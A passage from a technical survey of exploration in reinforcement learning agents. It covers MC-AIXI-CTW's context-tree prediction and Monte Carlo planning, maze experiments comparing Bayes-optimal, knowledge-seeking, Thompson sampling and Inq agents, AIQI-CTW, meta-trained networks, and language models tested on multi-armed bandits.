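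The destruction theorem and the results for Mentee and the pessimistic agent hold for general histories, including those with hidden states and situations that never recur. But they give no rates, and their reward guarantees start from whatever situation the agent has reached. None of these works proves that an agent in a general environment with traps can keep its regret, measured from the start, sublinear while asking for help less and less often.

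## 2011 to 2026: experiments with agents that can be run

No computer can run agents such as AIXI, Inq and AIQI in their ideal form, so researchers test versions that consider fewer environments and replace exact planning with sampling. Both changes affect how much the agent explores, so a poor result may come from the approximation rather than the agent's exploration rule.

MC-AIXI-CTW was the first practical approximation of AIXI. Veness, Ng and colleagues described it in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), and the journal version appeared in 2011.

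### Predicting with context trees

MC-AIXI-CTW writes its history as a string of bits and predicts each percept one bit at a time. Each model on its list is a tree. To make a prediction, the agent follows the branches that match the most recent bits, starting with the latest, until it reaches a leaf. The leaf holds a count of the zeros and ones that have followed the same recent bits. After a zeros and b ones, the probability that the next bit is a one is

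(b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1).

A leaf with three zeros and one one therefore gives a probability of 0.3.

The prior halves a tree's weight for each extra bit needed to describe its shape, so it favours small trees. Trees that cover only the last five bits can have 458,330 different shapes, and the trees in the experiments covered 32 to 96 bits. The context tree weighting (CTW) algorithm computes the exact average over all possible trees in time proportional to the number of bits covered.

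This prior also affects how attractive an untried action looks. Suppose an agent can sit in a chair or pull a lever, each percept is a single bit of reward, and the trees can use only the latest action. There are two trees, each with prior probability 1/2. One ignores the action, and the other keeps separate counts for sitting and pulling. The agent has sat down eight times without any reward. Both trees predicted this equally well, so each still has probability 1/2. The first gives the lever a 0.06 chance of reward and the second gives it 0.5. The average is 0.28, which is higher than the chair's 0.06, so the agent pulls the lever. If sitting had been rewarded all eight times, the lever's chance would be 0.72 against the chair's 0.94, and the agent would pull the lever only if it looked far enough ahead.

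The limit on the number of bits excludes some simple environments. The lock with the ten-press code keeps its place in the current group of presses however long the agent sits in the chair. If each step takes five bits, 96 bits cover 19 steps, so after 20 steps in the chair the agent can no longer tell how many presses it has made. Veness and colleagues warn that their agent will do badly wherever such trees predict badly, and they think it can't handle real images and sound.

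### Planning by sampling

To choose an action, MC-AIXI-CTW samples possible futures from its mixture, a method called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation has four stages:

1. Starting from the current history, choose actions by an upper-confidence rule like the one for bandits, and draw each percept from the mixture.
2. On reaching a history that no earlier simulation has reached, add it to the search tree.
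3. From there, take random actions until the simulation is m steps long.
4. Use the total reward to update the average for every history along the path.

When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average. The mixture learns from the simulated percepts during each simulation, so an action's average is higher if the action would reveal useful information. With unlimited simulations, the averages would converge to the exact values for plans of m steps.

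The upper-confidence bonus only spreads the search over imagined futures. Whether the agent explores in the real environment depends largely on m, the number of steps it plans ahead, which was between 2 and 12 in these experiments. In the earlier undiscounted choice between a known and an unknown option, an agent that plans 2 steps ahead tries the unknown one only if the probability that it is good is above 1/3. For an agent that plans 12 steps ahead, the threshold is 1/13. In the room with the ten-press code, opening the door yields more reward than staying in the chair only over more than 20 steps, so an agent that plans 12 steps ahead stays in the chair even if it knows the code.

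### Eight small tasks and a large one

Veness and colleagues therefore made the agent explore at random during a learning phase instead of relying on the planner to explore. The probability of a random action began between 0.9 and 0.9999 and gradually fell. They then switched exploration off and measured the average reward over 5,000 steps. The table lists the resources that gave near-optimal play. The share of random actions is calculated from their settings, and the last column gives the score when a simpler planner replaced the tree search.

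| Task | Learning steps | Random actions | Simulations per action in the test | Reward per step | Reward with simpler planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor of four identical cells | 5,000 | 2% | 250 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| cheese maze | 2,500 | 88% | 500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 36% | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 78% | 25,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4-by-4 grid of identical cells | 25,000 | 33% | 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
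| noughts and crosses | 500,000 | 79% | 2,500 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 95% | 5,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| three-card poker | 5 million | 0.2% | 250 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In Tiger, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other hides gold. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives 10. Listening gives −1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85 per cent of the time. Opening the other door is worth −6.5 on average after hearing the tiger once, and 6.7 after hearing it twice on the same side. A positive score therefore requires the agent to listen at least twice before opening a door. MC-AIXI-CTW scored 1.12, so it had learned to give up some reward for information about a hidden state.

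In Extended Tiger, a planning error can look like excessive caution. The agent must listen while seated, then stand up, then open a door. The simpler planner compares only the options for the next action and chooses later actions at random. With the same amount of learning, it scored −0.97 per step, about what an agent would get by listening forever.

MC-AIXI-CTW did at least as well on these tasks as two other agents that learn from their histories, U-Tree and Active-LZ. Veness and colleagues also tested MC-AIXI-CTW on a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ hidden states, in which the player senses only nearby walls, ghosts in its line of sight, and food that is in its line of sight or close enough to smell. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase them after eating a power pill.

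These scores show that a Bayesian mixture with a short planning horizon can learn small partially observable environments. Random actions supplied much of the data in most of the tasks, so we cannot infer from the scores whether a Bayes-optimal agent explores enough on its own. The tasks also contain no traps. In the heaven-and-hell environments, which do, an agent that started with random actions would have little better than an even chance of reaching heaven.

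Veness and colleagues also proved a version of Hutter's self-optimising theorem for ergodic environments that depend only on the last n steps. They say that applying it to MC-AIXI-CTW is not completely rigorous, because the theorem requires a countable list of environments, whereas their trees allow a continuous range of probabilities.

### Mazes with a hidden dispenser

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared agents with different exploration rules. Each agent started in the corner of a 10-by-10 maze and saw only which neighbouring tiles were walls. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 at each step. The penalty was 1 for walking onto an empty tile and 10 for bumping into a wall. The results are learning curves averaged over 50 runs.

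The agents used the same tree search as MC-AIXI-CTW, usually with 600 simulations per action and plans of six steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first six steps account for only 6 per cent of the total discount weight.

**Bayes-optimal agents.** One version knew the maze and only had to find the dispenser. Another was also unsure where the walls were, how many dispensers there were, and how often they gave reward. The second explored more and collected more reward, although it sometimes left a dispenser it had found to look for a better one. Both had almost stopped exploring by about step 150. This fits the theory that such an agent's exploration depends on its prior and eventually ends. But an agent that plans six steps ahead may also stop because the unexplored tiles are too far away, so the experiment does not isolate the effect Orseau proved.

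The experiment with knowledge-seeking agents agreed well with the theory. In the version with a known maze, the entropy-seeking agents stayed at the dispenser once they had found it, because its random rewards were the only thing they still could not predict. The information-seeking agent had nothing more to learn and wandered around, so it covered slightly more of the maze. When the walls were unknown too, its lead in coverage was much larger. In one run the information-seeking agent found the dispenser within 36 steps, ignored it, and had discovered more than 90 per cent of the maze by step 440.

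The Thompson sampling agent earned less than the Bayes-optimal one, and its results varied more. This is partly because Thompson sampling is a slow way to search a maze, since the agent draws a possible location for the dispenser, goes there and waits until the end of the planning period. The other cause is planning error. At most 28 of the 100 tiles lie within six steps of the starting corner, so the first draw has at least a 72 per cent chance of placing the dispenser beyond the planner's range, in which case the agent does nothing useful. The theorem for Thompson sampling assumes that the agent follows the best policy for the environment it has drawn, which this agent often couldn't do.

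The ranking also depends on how one measures computational effort. Thompson sampling plans in a single environment, which takes less computation than planning in a mixture of 100 environments. When Aslanides and colleagues gave each agent 100 milliseconds per action and had it plan ten steps ahead, the gap narrowed.

Another result shows that these curves can mislead. The Bayes-optimal agent did worse when the dispenser gave a reward every time than when it gave one with probability 0.75, although a reliable dispenser is easier to recognise. Aslanides and colleagues explain that the agent ruled out candidates so quickly that few remained, which made planning difficult with such a short horizon. In the maze with the reliable dispenser, an agent that always acted as if the first candidate consistent with its history were true did much better. Its list began with candidates that placed the dispenser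 near the starting corner, so it searched nearby tiles thoroughly before going further.

Aslanides and colleagues reported no results for BayesExp. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues tested it alongside Inq and Thompson sampling, with the same number of runs, number of simulations and planning horizon. The three agents performed about equally well in 10-by-10 mazes. In 20-by-20 mazes, Inq and BayesExp were again about equal, and Inq did better than Thompson sampling. The larger maze has 400 tiles, so a Thompson sampling agent's first draw is out of the planner's reach at least 93 per cent of the time, whereas Inq and BayesExp always have a reason to visit the nearest unexplored tile.

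Cohen and colleagues concluded that inquisitiveness is a practical way to explore when the list of environments is manageable. The tests support this for mazes, where exploring well mostly means visiting new tiles. Inq's distinguishing property in theory is that its value converges with probability one even if there is always something left to discover. The tests do not examine this property, because in a maze with one fixed dispenser, the search is over once the agent has found it. Inq's expeditions were also limited to six steps, too short for the 22-step path that may open later.

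### AIQI against MC-AIXI-CTW

In 2026, Kim and Lee built AIQI-CTW, a version of AIQI that uses context trees to predict its returns. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, three-card poker and the 4-by-4 grid, running each agent with eight random seeds. AIQI-CTW did better in all three tasks given the same computing time. It chooses actions much faster because it does not search through possible futures.

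The comparison used far less computation for MC-AIXI-CTW than the earlier experiments had.

| Task | Steps in the 2026 test | Simulations per action in 2026 | Learning steps for near-optimal play in 2011 | Simulations per action in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| three-card poker | 10,000 | 200 | 5 million | 250 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 10,000 | 40 | 25,000 | 500 |

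AIQI-CTW ran for 100,000 steps. The agents' exploration settings also differed. At rock-paper-scissors, MC-AIXI-CTW still had a 95 per cent chance of taking a random action when its learning phase ended at step 5,000, while AIQI-CTW had about a 61 per cent chance at the same step. Kim and Lee acknowledge that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation, so their result is about speed when computation is limited.

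The experiments do not test AIQI's guarantee, because they used 9 or 13 levels of rounding and 2 to 12 predictors, far fewer than the proof needs for ε = 0.1. Kim and Lee left out the extra predictors because only the proof needs them. The theorem also requires the context trees to include the true probabilities of the agent's returns, which they might not.

### Networks that learn to explore

An agent can also learn how to explore through practice. In memory-based meta-learning, researchers train a neural network on many short tasks drawn at random from a collection. On a new task, the trained network's weights stay fixed, and it adapts only through its memory of what has happened so far. In theory, a fully trained network behaves like a Bayes-optimal agent whose prior is the collection of tasks, because no other policy gets more reward on average across that collection.

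Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) checked this in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They used ten prediction tasks and four kinds of two-armed bandit, each lasting 20 steps, for which they could calculate the optimal behaviour exactly. They trained ten networks for each task and tested them over 500 episodes. The trained networks performed almost exactly as well as the Bayes-optimal agents.

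Mikulik and colleagues also examined what the networks remembered. In a bandit where each arm either gives a reward or doesn't, a Bayes-optimal agent needs to remember only how many times each arm has succeeded and failed. They trained another network to translate the memory into the optimal agent's record, and found that this record led to nearly the same choices. Translating in the other direction worked less well. They suspect that the networks also remember details that don't affect the best choice, such as the order of the results. Even untrained networks had memories that translated well in the bandit tasks, so similarity of memory is weak evidence on its own, and the match in behaviour is more convincing.

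This method can approximate Bayes-optimal exploration without an explicit prior or a search through futures at every step. But the choice of training tasks takes the place of the prior and brings the same problems. A network trained mostly on rooms where leaving the chair leads to hell will probably learn to stay seated, as an agent with a dogmatic prior would. Mikulik and colleagues also warn that in more complex tasks the network may be unable to represent the best policy, or training may fail to find it.

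*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) changes the training so that the networks treat unfamiliar situations differently. Suppose an agent has one pull left, one arm is known to pay half the time, and the other has an unknown chance of paying that averages 1/2 under the prior. A Bayes-optimal agent is indifferent between them, but a person who dislikes ambiguity would choose the known arm. The modified training produced networks that were sensitive to risk and to ambiguity in simple decision tasks. Aversion to ambiguity resembles the caution of Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, though without its theorem about unprecedented events.

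### Language models playing bandits

Language models can also adapt to a task described in their prompt without any change to their weights. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 could explore from the prompt alone, without special training. At each step, the prompt described a bandit problem and the results so far, and the model chose the next arm. The harder problem had five arms, one of which gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.4. The easier problem had four arms, one with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25.

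The prompts varied in five ways, including whether they hinted at the need to explore, whether they listed every past result or gave a summary, and whether they asked the model to reason step by step. Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 in 48 configurations, 20 times each; GPT-4 in ten, generally ten times each; and Llama 2 in 32, ten times each and only on the harder problem. Most tests lasted 100 steps. Rewards from so few short runs could not reliably separate good methods from bad ones, so the researchers looked for signs of lasting failure, such as never choosing the best arm in the second half of a run.

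With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 played 20 games of 500 steps on the harder problem. In more than 60 per cent of them, it chose the best arm only a few times and then never again. A greedy rule, which tries each arm once and then always picks the highest average, fails in the same way. If the best arm pays nothing on its first pull and another arm pays, the best arm's average stays at 0 while the other's stays above 0, so the greedy rule never returns to the best arm. With these five arms, this happens with probability

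0.4 × (1 − 0.6⁴) = 0.35.

Each step on an inferior arm reduces the reward by 0.2 on average, or by 100 over 500 steps. In other configurations the models had the opposite problem and kept choosing all the arms about equally often.

In the only configuration that explored satisfactorily, GPT-4 received a hint to explore, the number of pulls and average reward for each arm, and a request to reason step by step. Over 40 games of 200 steps each, it earned about as much as Thompson sampling. The same configuration failed without the pull counts and average rewards.

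The summary spares the model an important part of the task, because pull counts and averages are all the information a good bandit algorithm needs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that such averages help less when there are many arms or situations and the model has tried each only a few times. In a general environment, someone also has to decide which parts of the history to summarise. Bandits also have no hidden state and no traps, so success on them shows only that a model can compare a few options that never change. A model that fails at them still lacks something that exploration in general requires.

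This study used GPT models from June 2023, so its failure rates are not evidence about 2026 models. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes later bandit tests that distinguish when a prompt is enough from when the model needs an explicit bandit method. The survey still lists noisy, delayed or partially observable feedback as a subject for future work.
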